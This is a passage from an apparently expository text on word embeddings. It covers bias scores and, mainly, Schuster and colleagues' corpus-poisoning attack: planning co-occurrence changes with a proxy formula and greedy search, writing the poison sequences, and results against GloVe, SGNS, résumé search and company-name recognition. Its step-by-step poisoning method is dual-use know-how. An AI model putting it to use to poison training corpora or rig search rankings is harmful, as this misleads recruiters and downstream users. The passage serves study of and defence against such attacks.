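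A newer criticism of cosine similarity itself is that in many embeddings the vectors don't spread evenly in all directions, so even unrelated words have a positive cosine on average. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured an average cosine of 0.19 between random words in a GloVe table and 0.06 in a word2vec table. They corrected for this by whitening, which subtracts the average vector and rescales the table so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Across seven models, some of them contextual, and ten standard WEATs, the correction changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22 of 70 cases. Twelve results lost significance and ten gained it.

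Whitening changed relatively few results for the static embeddings, 1 test of 10 for GloVe and 3 for word2vec. One of those 3 was the science and arts test, where the word2vec result stopped being significant. Whitening brought GloVe's similarities closer to human ratings on WordSim-353, raising the correlation from 0.48 to 0.59, but made word2vec's slightly worse, from 0.69 to 0.66. Whether word2vec shows a significant association between science and gender therefore depends on a processing step that isn't clearly an improvement.

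Scores can also differ between laboratories. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, reused Brunet and colleagues' method on Simple Wikipedia, with the same number of articles, vocabulary size and GloVe settings. She gave biased articles less weight instead of deleting them, which lowered the science and arts score from 0.577 to 0.461. Brunet and colleagues' starting score was 0.957. For instruments and weapons, the starting scores were even further apart, at 1.04 and 0.108. Both were averages over ten runs, and Brunet and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.213 between runs for that test, so random seeds are an unlikely explanation. An unreported difference in how the text was prepared or the score was calculated seems more plausible. This is a reason to trust comparisons within one experiment more than absolute WEAT scores.

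The score is calculated from the word vectors, so the deletions must have moved the vectors for at least some of the test words. Brunet and colleagues also projected the words onto an axis running from the male words to the female ones, and after the deletions the science and arts words shifted along it in the expected directions. This check isn't fully independent, because the axis came from the same male and female words, including "hers". The large change in word2vec also suggests that the deletions affected more than the score.

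The rest of the embedding table seemed unaffected. Brunet and colleagues tested each model on analogies such as "Madrid is to Spain as Paris is to what?" and saw no apparent change from the original accuracy of about 54% on the New York Times. That is reassuring for the vocabulary as a whole, but it is weak evidence about targeted words, because a large shift in two or three rare words would hardly change an average over many unrelated questions. An attacker could therefore probably move one word without affecting the result of this usual quality check.

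## How does an attacker work out what text to add?

Deleting well-chosen articles can reverse a WEAT score, but an attacker who wants to link two words that nobody has used together has to add text, and influence functions can't predict the effect of added text. Schuster and colleagues therefore worked on the co-occurrence counts instead of the trained model. Their method first finds which counts to raise and by how much, then produces text that raises them.

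### What the attacker knows and wants

The victim is about to train an embedding on a large public corpus. Few corpora are big enough to represent a whole language, so the attacker can often guess which one the victim will use. For example, Schuster and colleagues suggest Wikipedia for word-by-word translation and Twitter for finding names in tweets. The attacker also knows the training method and its settings, since both are normally public, but the attack still worked when the attacker had only a small sample of the corpus and used settings very different from the victim's. The attacker doesn't need to know the details of the systems that will use the embedding.

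The attacker can add sequences of up to 11 words to the corpus, but cannot control the training program, the random seed or the finished vectors. Schuster and colleagues also consider a stronger attacker who can edit existing text, as people can on Wikipedia.

One measure of an attack's size is the larger of two numbers: how many sequences the attacker adds, and how often the most repeated word appears in them. If an attacker adds 500 sequences with the same word at the centre of each, and no other word appears more than 500 times, the size is 500, even though the text may run to 5,500 words. If "phone" appears 700 times across the sequences, the size is 700. An attacker therefore can't reduce the measured size by packing the same number of copies of a word into fewer sequences.

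The word whose vector the attacker wants to move is the source word, s, and a word it should move towards is a target word, t. An attacker may have either of two goals. With a proximity goal, the attacker has a fixed budget and wants the source word to end up closer to some words (the set POS) and further from others (the set NEG). The quantity to maximise is

Q = ( Σ cos(s, t) over t in POS − Σ cos(s, t) over t in NEG ) / ( |POS| + |NEG| )

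where |POS| and |NEG| are the numbers of words in the two sets.

With a rank goal, the attacker tries to make the source word s one of the r nearest neighbours of the target word t, using the smallest possible change. This requires cos(s, t) to be at least as high as the target's similarity to its current r-th neighbour. Neighbour rank isn't symmetric, so having the target on the source word's list isn't enough; the source word must be on the target's list. If a search engine adds a query word's neighbours to the query, a search for the target will then also look for documents that contain the source word.

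### A formula in place of retraining

Planning an attack by adding some text, retraining, checking the similarity and trying again is impractical because there are far too many possible changes. With a vocabulary of 400,000 words and 30 possible amounts by which to raise each count, an attacker has 12 million options at every step, and Schuster and colleagues' searches took between 8,000 and about 20,000 steps. Testing a single option would mean training on the whole corpus, probably many times to average out the randomness.

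Their solution is a formula that needs only the counts and stands in for the similarity that training would produce. It starts from the matrix that the training method approximately factorises, with negative entries set to zero:

Mᵢⱼ = max( log Xᵢⱼ − Bᵢ − Bⱼ, 0 )

The numbers Bᵢ and Bⱼ correct for how common the two words are. For SGNS, the attacker sets Bᵢ = log rᵢ − ½ log(N/k), which makes M the shifted PPMI matrix, with entries max(PMI(i, j) − log k, 0). For GloVe, Bᵢ is the learned constant bᵢ, which the attacker can get by training the model once on the unaltered corpus. A newly invented word has no learned constant yet, so the attacker uses the average for existing words with the same counts.

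The first-order form of the formula measures how strongly the two words appear together. Let h(c) = max(log c − Bₛ − Bₜ, 0), which is the matrix entry the pair would have if it had co-occurred c times. Then

sim₁(s, t) = h(Xₛₜ) / √( h(rₛ) · h(rₜ) )

Here rₛ is the total of the source word's row, so h(rₛ) is the entry the pair would have if every one of the source word's co-occurrences had been with the target. Dividing by the square root keeps the result between 0 and 1. (In practice, a tiny positive number replaces zero in the denominator.)

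The second-order form compares the company the two words keep. It is the cosine between their rows of M, the same calculation as in the android and tulip example:

sim₂(s, t) = cos( Mₛ, Mₜ )

The combined form is the average of the two:

sim₁₊₂(s, t) = ½ sim₁(s, t) + ½ sim₂(s, t)

The cosine between two rows of M should resemble the cosine between the corresponding trained word vectors. If the factorisation reproduced M exactly, each entry of the source word's row would be wₛ · cⱼ, the dot product of its word vector and a context vector. The whole row would then be the word vector after a linear transformation that is the same for every word. This transformation keeps parallel vectors parallel, but it can stretch some directions more than others and so change the angles between other vectors. The two cosines should therefore rise and fall together without being equal.

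The formula's correlation with real embeddings depends on the matrix it uses. The correlation is 0.56 for GloVe, using the combined form and GloVe's own matrix, and 0.47 for SGNS, using the second-order form and the shifted PPMI matrix. If the two matrices are swapped, no form of the formula exceeds 0.36 for GloVe or 0.32 for SGNS. A cruder matrix of plain logarithms, with no correction for word frequency, reaches 0.50 for GloVe but only 0.34 for SGNS. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing which method the victim will use.

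### Why the correlation isn't enough

A formula can describe existing embeddings fairly well and still be a poor guide to changing them. The correlations between the formula and the embeddings come from ordinary text, whereas the attacker looks for changes that raise the formula's value with as little added text as possible. If the formula overstates the effect of a pattern that is rare in ordinary text, such as a word that appears only in odd lists of nouns, the search is likely to lead the attacker to that pattern.

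The correlations also cover 250,000 random word pairs, most of which are presumably barely related. Success at a rank goal depends on small differences among the target's closest neighbours, and a formula that separates related words from unrelated ones may still order those neighbours badly. Retraining also moves the target and its other neighbours, at least slightly.

A correlation of about 0.5 could understate how useful the formula is, because some of the scatter probably comes from peculiarities of individual words that stay much the same when the text changes. An attacker working on one pair of words only needs the real similarity to rise when the formula's value rises. Schuster and colleagues assume that it does and support this with a plot of the two values. They also found that the formula's value for GloVe, recalculated after retraining, was close to what they had predicted. This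 confirms only that the attacker can predict the new matrix, not that the word vectors change accordingly.

For SGNS, the formula leaves out the similarity between contexts, among other things. *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde, 2019) illustrates this with "party" and "government". In one British corpus, "communist" often described a party but rarely a government, so the two nouns had few contexts in common. But "communist" and "british" both appeared with words such as "authorities". SGNS can therefore give "communist" and "british" similar context vectors, which makes the vectors for "party" and "government" more similar too. A PPMI row has separate columns for "communist" and "british", and the cosine between rows doesn't account for any similarity between those columns.

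A test of this used artificial word pairs, with three groups of ten words. Words in the first group shared their contexts. Words in the second had no contexts in common, but their contexts all appeared with the same other words. Words in the third shared neither contexts nor the words that appeared with those contexts.

| What the words had in common | Average cosine, PPMI | Average cosine, SGNS |
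|---|---|---|
| The same contexts | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Different contexts that appear with the same words | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The "second-order" in the paper's title refers to the middle row, which is one step further removed than second-order proximity as defined earlier. The artificial data are much tidier than any real corpus, so the size of the effect means little, but the effect helps explain why the correlation for SGNS is only 0.47. Schlechtweg and colleagues also added such indirect evidence to a small corpus of real text as extra word pairs. This improved PPMI's agreement with human similarity ratings in one of three settings and never improved SGNS's, which is consistent with SGNS already using that evidence. An attacker may therefore be able to move an SGNS vector by adding text that places the source word near words that merely resemble the target's contexts,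 even when the formula's value stays at zero.

For a rank goal, the attacker also has to convert the similarity of the target's r-th neighbour into a value of the formula. Using the value for that neighbour alone would be risky, because very rare words sometimes turn up as close neighbours of words they have little to do with, and ranks differ between training runs. Schuster and colleagues therefore take the highest value among the words ranked just above and just below r, and add a small safety margin. A larger margin requires more text but gives a better chance of success.

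### New words and established words

The second-order formula treats new and established words differently, as the android and tulip table shows. "Android" has the counts 8, 8, 0, 0 with "phone", "app", "soil" and "seed", "tulip" has 0, 0, 8, 8, and the filler word has 16 with each. Suppose an attacker invents the word "zorbel" and gives it the counts 2, 2, 0, 0. The table's total rises from 96 to 100 and the "phone" column from 24 to 26, so chance predicts 4 · 26 / 100 = 1.04 co-occurrences of "zorbel" with "phone". The actual count of 2 is nearly twice that, so the PMI is 0.94, and it is the same for "app". The PPMI row of "zorbel" is therefore (0.94, 0.94, 0, 0), which points in the same direction as the row of "android", so their similarity is 1 even though the two words have never appeared together.

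If the attacker gives the same four co-occurrences to "tulip" instead, that word's row total becomes 20. The number of co-occurrences with "phone" expected by chance is then 20 · 26 / 100 = 5.2. The actual number is only 2, so the PPMI is zero, and the similarity of "tulip" to "android" stays at 0.

| Word changed | Co-occurrences added | New counts | New PPMI row | Similarity to "android" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
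| zorbel (new) | 2 with "phone", 2 with "app" | 2, 2, 0, 0 | (0.94, 0.94, 0, 0) | 1 |
| tulip | 2 with "phone", 2 with "app" | 2, 2, 8, 8 | (0, 0, 0.74, 0.74) | 0 |
| tulip | 12 with "phone", 12 with "app" | 12, 12, 8, 8 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | undefined |
| tulip | 13 with "phone", 13 with "app" | 13, 13, 8, 8 | (0.03, 0.03, 0, 0) | 1 |
| tulip | 12 with "phone" only | 12, 0, 8, 8 | (0.36, 0, 0.36, 0.36) | 0.26 |

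If the attacker adds equal numbers of co-occurrences with "phone" and "app", the similarity does not change until each count has risen by more than 12. At exactly 12, every count for "tulip" matches what chance predicts, so its row is all zeros. At 13, the associations with "phone" and "app" are barely positive, those with "soil" and "seed" are gone, and the similarity jumps to 1. This takes 26 added co-occurrences, which is more than the 16 "tulip" started with, while the new word needed 4.

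The choice of which counts to raise also matters. Twelve co-occurrences with "phone" alone give "tulip" a similarity of 0.26, but twelve with "phone" and twelve with "app" give it no similarity.

The sudden jump comes from having only four columns, two of which cross zero at the same time. In a real matrix with hundreds of thousands of columns, different entries cross zero at different times, and training compresses them all into a few hundred numbers, so real embeddings move more gradually. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, measured this with the CBOW variant of word2vec on 482 million words of Wikipedia. They took eight words, including "bridges", "boss" and "jobs", and replaced each with seven artificial words of equal frequency. The first appeared only in genuine contexts. The share of random contexts then rose by a sixth with each artificial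 word, until the last had only random contexts. The vectors turned only moderately away from their original direction while some genuine contexts remained. With none left, the vector was almost at right angles to the original.

PMI may explain why. If a word appears with a certain context ten times as often as chance, and five sixths of its occurrences then become random, the ratio falls to 10/6 + 5/6, or 2.5, which is still well above chance. Random text weakens the word's associations without adding new ones, so most of its row keeps the same pattern. An attacker's text is more effective than random text because it adds the same new associations every time. Wilson and Schakel didn't test that case, though they proposed mixing the contexts of two real words as a further experiment.

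Their other experiment is a reason to doubt the perfect score for "zorbel". They split words such as "squad" and "mercury" into artificial words that had the same contexts but different frequencies. The direction of the vectors changed gradually with frequency, so a rare word doesn't get quite the same vector as a common word with the same contexts. A new word also has to occur often enough for the training program to keep it, which in these experiments meant at least 128 times.

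Even so, the difference between new and established words should hold outside the toy table. The attacker writes all the text that contains a new word, so a fairly small amount can determine the word's position in the embedding space. An established word already appears in the corpus, and the attacker has to add enough text to counter those existing uses. A product name or slang term that has only just appeared is therefore an easier source word than "tulip".

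### Searching for the cheapest change

The attacker represents the plan as a change vector, which lists how much to add to the source word's co-occurrence count with each word in the vocabulary. They then search for a change vector that raises the formula's value as much as possible with as little added text as possible.

Gradient methods, which train most neural networks, measure how the result responds to a tiny change in each number and then adjust all the numbers accordingly. Schuster and colleagues found that these methods made poor use of the added text. Most entries in the source word's row of M are zero, and a tiny increase in the count leaves them at zero, so the slope is zero. The same thing happens in the toy table when an attacker adds co-occurrences of "tulip" with "phone" alone. The first six don't change the similarity, and the seventh starts to raise it. Starting the search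 from higher values doesn't solve the problem, because the limit on the size of the attack soon pushes most entries back to zero. Gradient methods can also settle on increases such as 0.013, which no text can produce.

Schuster and colleagues use a greedy search instead, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment:

1. Start with a change vector of zeros.
2. For every word in the vocabulary, consider raising its entry by 1/5, 2/5 and so on up to 30/5. (With a window of five words, a single co-occurrence has a weight of between 1/5 and 5/5.)
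3. For each option, divide the gain in the formula's value by the increase in the size of the attack.
4. Make the change with the highest ratio.
5. Repeat until the formula's value passes the threshold for a rank goal, or until the attack reaches its size limit.

The larger steps let the search get past the flat region near zero. It would still get stuck on the toy table, because the largest step is 6 and "tulip" needs 7. Flat regions are usually much shorter in a real corpus. If the source word has a row total of 10,000, a context word has a column total of 100,000 and the whole matrix adds up to 10 billion, chance predicts only 0.1 co-occurrences, so a single one is well above chance. If the attacker can edit existing text, the search can also include negative steps, which represent co-occurrences to remove.

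Calculating every option from scratch would take too long, since each one involves two rows as long as the vocabulary. The program therefore stores a few intermediate results: the row totals, the lengths of the relevant rows and the dot products between the source word's row and the target rows. These are quick to update when one entry is raised, so the time needed to test an option no longer depends on the size of the vocabulary. A graphics processor can test all the options at once, and a search typically takes minutes. For rank goals, the program also skips any context word, other than the target itself, whose entry is zero for both the source and the target, because raising that entry would only make the source word less like the target.

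A greedy search never reconsiders its earlier choices, so it can miss a better combination, but the loss is limited for certain submodular functions. A function that assigns a value to every set of items is submodular if adding an item to a set gains at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the first. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, give the example of sensors that each cover a circular area. A new sensor adds less coverage when there are already many others, because more of its circle overlaps with theirs. If a function is submodular and never falls when an item is added, a greedy search that chooses a fixed number of items reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

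To apply this to the attack, Schuster and colleagues treat each 1/5 of a co-occurrence as a separate item, with a million identical items for every word, so choosing a change vector means choosing a set of items. For the second-order formula and a proximity goal, they prove that the greedy search achieves at least 63% of the largest gain possible at the same size. The proof assumes a simplified search that always moves in steps of 1/5, and a simpler measure of the attack's size. It also assumes that the objective is submodular and never falls as the attacker adds more, though they acknowledge that submodularity doesn't hold in practice.

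Neither assumption holds in the toy table. The first six co-occurrences of "tulip" with "phone" don't raise the similarity but the seventh does, so the returns increase at first. Later they turn negative. Twelve co-occurrences with "phone" alone give a similarity of 0.26, but 24 give only 0.24, because "phone" appears so often with "tulip" that it is less distinctive of "android".

Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives when a function is only roughly submodular. Their result, for functions that never fall when an item is added, is that a greedy search reaches at least this share of the best possible value:

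(1/α) · (1 − e^(−αγ))

The submodularity ratio γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the largest number for which the separate gains from any group of items add up to at least γ times the gain from adding the whole group at once. The curvature α, also between 0 and 1, measures how far the gain from an item can shrink as others are added. A submodular function has γ = 1, and with the worst curvature, α = 1, the formula gives the familiar 63% guarantee. If γ is 0.5 instead, the guarantee drops to 39%. In the toy table, seven co-occurrences with "phone" gain nothing separately but something together, so γ is 0 and the guarantee drops to zero.

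The search may still work well. Schuster and colleagues tracked the possible gains during the first 10,000 steps of searches for 100 word pairs. Nearly all the gains that were positive at one step were the same or smaller at the next. The share was lower later on, possibly because of rounding errors in very small numbers. Bian and colleagues also define a less demanding version of γ that uses only the sets the greedy search passes through as starting points, so diminishing gains along that path are encouraging. The guarantee would apply only to the formula's value. A search could find the best possible change vector and still fail if the trained vectors didn't follow the formula.

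### From counts to text

The last step is to write text that produces the chosen counts. The text doesn't have to make sense, because the counts ignore grammar. Two copies of the sequence "phone zorbel app" give "zorbel" the counts 2, 2, 0, 0 from the toy table, since neighbouring words have a weight of 1.

Schuster and colleagues produce two kinds of sequence. The first raises the first-order part of the formula and contains only the source word and a target word, side by side. The attacker repeats this pair until the count is high enough. Alternating the two words several times in one sequence would raise the count two or three times as much for each use of the source word, but a simple filter could remove such sequences because they rarely occur in real text.

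The second kind of sequence raises the second-order part and surrounds the source word with ten others. The program starts with sequences that contain only the source word. It then takes the context words in the change vector one at a time and adds each to enough sequences to bring its count with the source word close to the planned amount. With a window of five words and word2vec's weights, the ten places around the source word have a total weight of 2 · (5/5 + 4/5 + 3/5 + 2/5 + 1/5) = 6. A change vector whose second-order entries add up to 600 therefore needs at least 100 sequences, or 1,100 words. Raising the source word's count with the target by 600 takes 600 separate pairs, about six times as many sequences. The greedy search accounts for this difference by dividing each gain by the amount of added text it requires.

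The ten surrounding words also co-occur with one another, which slightly changes their own rows in the matrix. Schuster and colleagues treat these side effects as negligible. Their program places all the words in under a minute, and the attacks it produces are nearly as small as the planned counts allow.

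## How well does the attack work, and what happens to systems built on the embedding?

Schuster and colleagues planned their attacks with a formula, then tested them by adding the attack text to the training data, retraining the embedding and checking where the words ended up. They tested 100 random pairs of words, and then three systems that use word embeddings: a résumé search engine, a program that finds company names in tweets, and a word-for-word translator.

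### A hundred random word pairs

Schuster and colleagues tested the attack on the full text of Wikipedia as of January 2018. They drew 100 pairs of source and target words from the 100,000 most common words. For each pair, they tried to bring the source word as close to the target as possible with a budget of 1,250, which allows at most 1,250 added sequences. They put each sequence on its own line of the training file, shuffled the lines and trained a new embedding with standard settings. They did not edit Wikipedia, so the experiment tests the effect of the added text but not whether an attacker could get it into the corpus.

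Before the attack, the typical source word was about halfway down the target's neighbour list, as expected for two random words from a vocabulary of 400,000. No source word was among its target's ten nearest neighbours.

| Training method | Budget | Median rank before | Median rank after | Average rise in cosine | Source words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 100 dimensions | 1,250 | 192,073 | 2 | 0.64 | 72 |
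| GloVe, 300 dimensions | 1,250 | not reported | 1 | 0.60 | 87 |
| SGNS | 1,250 | 182,550 | 37 | 0.50 | 35 |
| SGNS | 2,500 | 182,550 | 10 | 0.56 | 49 |
| CBOW | 1,250 | 219,691 | 204 | 0.45 | 25 |
| CBOW | 2,500 | 219,691 | 26 | 0.55 | 35 |

A budget of 1,250 sequences of 11 words adds at most 13,750 words to the corpus. Levy and Goldberg's copy of English Wikipedia, from a few years earlier, had 1.5 billion tokens. One attack would add less than 0.001% to a corpus of that size, or about one word in 110,000. The 2018 text was probably longer, which would make the share smaller. Schuster and colleagues put all 100 attacks into the same corpus, adding up to 1.4 million words, or about 0.09%. The attacks could have interfered with one another, but 100 pairs drawn from 100,000 words would seldom have many neighbours in common.

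Schuster and colleagues seem to have trained only one embedding for each setting, so random variation between training runs could explain the smaller differences between rows of the table, though not a move from 192,000th place to 2nd.

The attack also works on a version of CBOW that its theory doesn't cover. This version uses hierarchical softmax, which replaces the negative samples with a tree of two-way choices leading to the predicted word. Nobody had shown that it factorises a matrix, as SGNS does. The attack, though built on matrix factorisation, still moved the typical source word from 220,000th place to 204th, and to 26th with twice the budget. It therefore doesn't depend on Levy and Goldberg's theorem holding exactly. It may be enough that the embedding method learns from which words appear near each other.

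The attack raised cosine similarity less in 300-dimensional GloVe than in 100-dimensional GloVe, but the source word reached better ranks. With more dimensions, other words are probably less similar to the target, so the source word needs less similarity to outrank them.

The benchmark's words were drawn at random from the 100,000 most common, so about nine in ten rank below the 10,000th. Schuster and colleagues describe them as relatively common, but few people would call most of them common. In the Twitter corpus from another of their experiments, a word ranked around 50,000th appeared only about 250 times. The Wikipedia counts will differ, but 1,250 new occurrences could be a large addition for many of the source words. The median is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to move a word like "war" or "music", which appears far more often.

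### Why SGNS was harder to move

Schuster and colleagues repeated the benchmark with the first-order, second-order and combined forms of the formula, always with a budget of 1,250.

| Formula used to plan the attack | GloVe, median rank | GloVe, top ten | SGNS, median rank | SGNS, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order only | 3 | 61 | 1,079 | 7 |
| Second-order only, with GloVe's matrix | 4 | 63 | 37 | 35 |
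| Both, with GloVe's matrix | 2 | 72 | 69 | 30 |
| Second-order only, with the shifted PPMI matrix | not reported | not reported | 226 | 15 |
| Both, with the shifted PPMI matrix | not reported | not reported | 264 | 17 |

The attack in the first row needs no planning. The attacker just writes the source word and the target word side by side, up to 1,250 times. Against GloVe, this put 61 of the 100 source words among their targets' ten nearest neighbours, compared with 72 for the best planned attack. Against SGNS, it did so for only 7.

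The clearest reason for the difference between the two methods is that GloVe's summed vectors reflect first-order proximity (how often two words appear together), while those of SGNS mostly don't. To move a word in SGNS, an attacker has to surround it with words that usually appear near the target, and needs the greedy search and the formula to identify them.

How each method weights its errors may also matter. Suppose a source word already has 10,000 co-occurrences with one context word, and the attacker adds 10 with another. In SGNS, the weight of a pair grows roughly in proportion to its count, so the old context has about 1,000 times the weight of the new one. GloVe's weight stops growing at a count of 100, so the old context has a weight of 1 and the new one about 0.18, a ratio of less than 6. A few new co-occurrences therefore have much more influence on a GloVe vector than on an SGNS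 vector. Schuster and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

In the last two rows of the table, attacks planned with GloVe's matrix put 35 source words in the top ten, and those planned with the shifted PPMI matrix put only 15 there. This is odd because the shifted PPMI matrix predicted SGNS similarities on ordinary text much better than GloVe's matrix did. The formula that best describes an embedding therefore isn't necessarily the best one for attacking it. Schuster and colleagues were surprised that GloVe's matrix worked against SGNS at all.

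Schuster and colleagues could have made their attack on word2vec stronger by putting the added text at the end of the file. Word2vec reads the text in order, and they found that their sequences had much more effect there, probably because less text came afterwards to undo the changes to the vectors. They shuffled the lines anyway, since an attacker usually can't choose where the added text goes. The SGNS and CBOW figures could therefore be too low for a corpus kept in date order, where the newest text comes last.

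### Attacking with partial knowledge

An attacker may not have the victim's exact corpus or settings. To test how much this matters, Schuster and colleagues planned attacks using a random 10% of Wikipedia's articles, then tested them on embeddings trained on all of Wikipedia. They found the best changes for the sample with a tenth of the budget, then multiplied those changes by ten.

That scaling works because PMI is a ratio, so multiplying every count by ten doesn't change it. A random tenth of the articles gives nearly the same associations as the full set, at least for words common enough to appear in it regularly.

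| Attacker's method and text | Victim's method and text | Formula | Median rank | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, same settings, 10% sample | GloVe, full Wikipedia | Both | 2 | 79 |
| GloVe, other settings, 10% sample | GloVe, full Wikipedia | Both | 2 | 75 |
| GloVe, same settings, 10% sample | GloVe, full Wikipedia | Second-order | 7 | 57 |
| SGNS, 10% sample | GloVe, full Wikipedia | Second-order | 110 | 11 |
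| GloVe, 10% sample | SGNS, full Wikipedia | Second-order | 152 | 19 |

When the attacker used the sample, 79 words reached the top ten, compared with 72 for the full text, a difference small enough to be noise. Using the wrong GloVe settings also made little difference, even with 50 dimensions instead of 100 and a window of 15 words instead of 10.

The attack was less effective when the attacker planned for the wrong embedding method. Against GloVe with the second-order formula, the number of words in the top ten fell from 57 to 11 when the attacker had planned for SGNS. Planning for GloVe when the victim used SGNS left 19 in the top ten, compared with 35 for an attacker who had the full text and word2vec's own counts. Median ranks of 110 and 152 are still a large rise for words that started around 190,000th, and would be enough to distort a study that compares similarities across the vocabulary.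 They would do little for an attacker who needs a word to be among the first five neighbours, for example to manipulate a search engine that adds five related words to each query.

Brunet and colleagues similarly found that deleting articles chosen for their effect on GloVe also changed the word2vec score. Changes to the counts seem to carry over to other methods, but fine adjustments to the neighbour list carry over less well.

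Schuster and colleagues also simulated a victim who trains on Wikipedia mixed with an equal amount of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, while the attacker knows only about the Wikipedia half. To save time, they used a corpus about a fifth the size of Wikipedia and cut the attack budget to match, at 250 sequences. Mixing in a second source of the same size gave no real protection, since the median rank was again 2 and 68 words ranked in the top ten.

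The attack doesn't require much equipment. Counting the co-occurrences and training the attacker's own GloVe model took about four hours on 12 processor cores, and the attacker can reuse the results for any number of word pairs. The search took three and a half minutes per pair on one consumer graphics card.

### Adding text and deleting it

An attacker can delete text from Wikipedia as well as add it, so Schuster and colleagues tested whether deletions help. They attacked GloVe with a budget of 1,000, using three word pairs from the slogans in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* ("war" and "peace", "freedom" and "slavery", "ignorance" and "strength"). Allowing deletions hardly improved the result.

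For the same effort, an attacker will nearly always do better by creating new associations than by weakening old ones. A likely reason is that GloVe's formula uses the logarithm of co-occurrence counts. Removing 100 of a pair's 10,000 co-occurrences lowers the logarithm by 0.01, while adding 100 to a pair that has only 1 raises it by 4.6.

Deletion worked much better for Brunet and colleagues, but they removed whole articles, and the words that moved most were rare. The Orwell words are mostly common, and three pairs are too few to rule out that deletion would help when the source word is rarer.

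### Résumé search

The first of the three applications is a search engine that recruiters might use to find candidates. Many search engines expand a query by adding related words, so a search for "iOS" also finds résumés that mention similar terms. One way to choose these words is to take the query word's nearest neighbours in an embedding.

An applicant could exploit this by inventing a meaningless string of letters, putting it in a résumé where it looks harmless (as a Skype name, for instance), and poisoning Wikipedia so that the string becomes the nearest neighbour of "iOS". A recruiter who searches for "iOS" then unknowingly searches for the string too.

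This is especially effective because Elasticsearch, the search engine in the experiment, gives a document more points for matching a rare word than a common one. A made-up string that appears in only one résumé is as rare as possible, so once the string is in the expanded query, that résumé gets a large bonus that no other résumé can get.

Schuster and colleagues used about 2,000 résumés and 700 job titles from a mailing list for cybersecurity professionals, with the job titles as queries. They took 20 words common in the queries and dropped two that had no vector, leaving 18 targets, including "iOS", "Python", "devops" and "analyst". For each target, they picked 20 résumés that contained the word and added a copy of each containing a made-up string. The victim trained GloVe or SGNS on the poisoned Wikipedia.

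Against GloVe, the made-up word became its target's nearest neighbour in 11 of 18 cases, with an average of 211 added sequences in the successful cases. A larger safety margin in the planning raised this to 17 of 18 but took an average of 661 sequences. Against SGNS, with the same larger margin, the made-up word became the nearest neighbour in only 7 of 18 cases and was among the five nearest in 11.

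The next table gives the median position of the attacker's résumé in the search results before and after a successful attack. The search engine expands each query word with its 1, 3 or 5 nearest neighbours.

| Neighbours added per query word | Query is the target word alone | Query is the full job title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 → 1 | 103 → 6 |
| 3 | 103 → 5 | 108 → 10 |
| 5 | 107 → 10 | 111 → 14 |

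When the search engine expanded a one-word query with one neighbour, the typical résumé rose from 88th to first. The effect was weaker when it added more neighbours, presumably because other résumés could then score points for the extra ones. At ten results per page, the résumé moved from around the tenth page to the first in most of these settings. Schuster and colleagues found that the poisoning worked better than simply adding real words from the expanded queries to the résumé.

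Those medians cover only the cases in which the made-up word had become a close neighbour, so an attacker facing SGNS would often see no effect. The résumés also already contained the target word, so the attack moved a relevant candidate up the list. It's less clear what it would do for someone with no relevant experience. The search engine seems to have given added neighbours the same weight as words the recruiter typed. Giving them less weight would probably reduce the effect.

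### Company names in tweets

The second application is named-entity recognition, which finds names in text and labels each by type, such as person, place or company. It's useful for spotting new products and companies on social media, where many names are too recent to appear in the labelled training examples. For those names, a recogniser can use the embedding instead. If a word's vector is close to those of known companies, the word is probably a company.

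Schuster and colleagues trained GloVe on about 45 million English tweets from October 2018. They then trained two name recognisers on a public set of labelled social media posts. The first used only the GloVe vectors, and the second also used the letters of each word and vectors from a contextual model. The first had an F1 score of 32 out of 100 and the second had 42. (F1 combines the share of names that a program finds with the share of its finds that are right.) The test used about 65 one-word company names that had never been labelled as companies in the training examples.

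To hide a company, the attacker moves its name towards the five most common place names in the training examples and away from the five nearest company names. Company names are established words, so the budget for each one depended on how often it already appeared. For a name with 8,000 occurrences, the three budgets were 200, 2,000 and 4,000. At the largest budget, the fuller recogniser labelled 6 company names correctly, down from 12. That recogniser also used letters and contextual vectors, which the attack did not change, so the static vectors must have influenced its decisions considerably.

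The largest attack used about half as many new mentions as the name already had, which is much more work than inventing a word. A well-planned attack might need fewer mentions, because Schuster and colleagues created the largest attack by doubling the changes for the next largest instead of running a new search.

The reverse attack is meant to make a new name look like a company. The source word, "evilcorporation", didn't appear in the tweets. The fuller recogniser would have used the letters "corporation" as a clue, so Schuster and colleagues couldn't test it on that word directly. Instead, they assigned the poisoned vector to the real company names in the test. For comparison, they assigned the same names the vector that the recogniser uses for unknown words. The recogniser labelled 7 names correctly with the unknown-word vector and 25 with the vector from an attack of 2,500 sequences.

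That is also about twice as many as the 12 the recogniser got right with the names' original vectors. Apparently, it classified an artificial word placed among the best-known companies as a company more readily than it did most real companies.

In the text describing this experiment, the attacker moves "evilcorporation" towards the five most common place names, but the table of parameters lists the five most common companies. The table is almost certainly right, because moving the word towards place names should make it look less like a company, and the attack made it look much more like one. Anyone repeating the experiment would still want to check which list was used.

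An attack of 2,500 sequences adds about one line for every 18,000 tweets. It makes the source word about as frequent as the 10,000th most common word in the corpus, a frequency similar to that of the misspelling "incase".

The recognisers' overall accuracy barely changed in these experiments. A developer who retrained on the poisoned embedding and checked the usual test score would see nothing wrong, because a handful of company names make up a tiny part of the test. Brunet and colleagues' deletions likewise did not show up in the analogy test. To catch an attack like this, a developer would have to check the specific names that someone has a reason to manipulate.

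The counts are small, though, and the recognisers weren't very good. Six fewer names could be partly due to chance if retraining a recogniser on a clean embedding also changes a few answers. The rise from 7 to 25 is harder to explain by chance.

### Word-for-word translation

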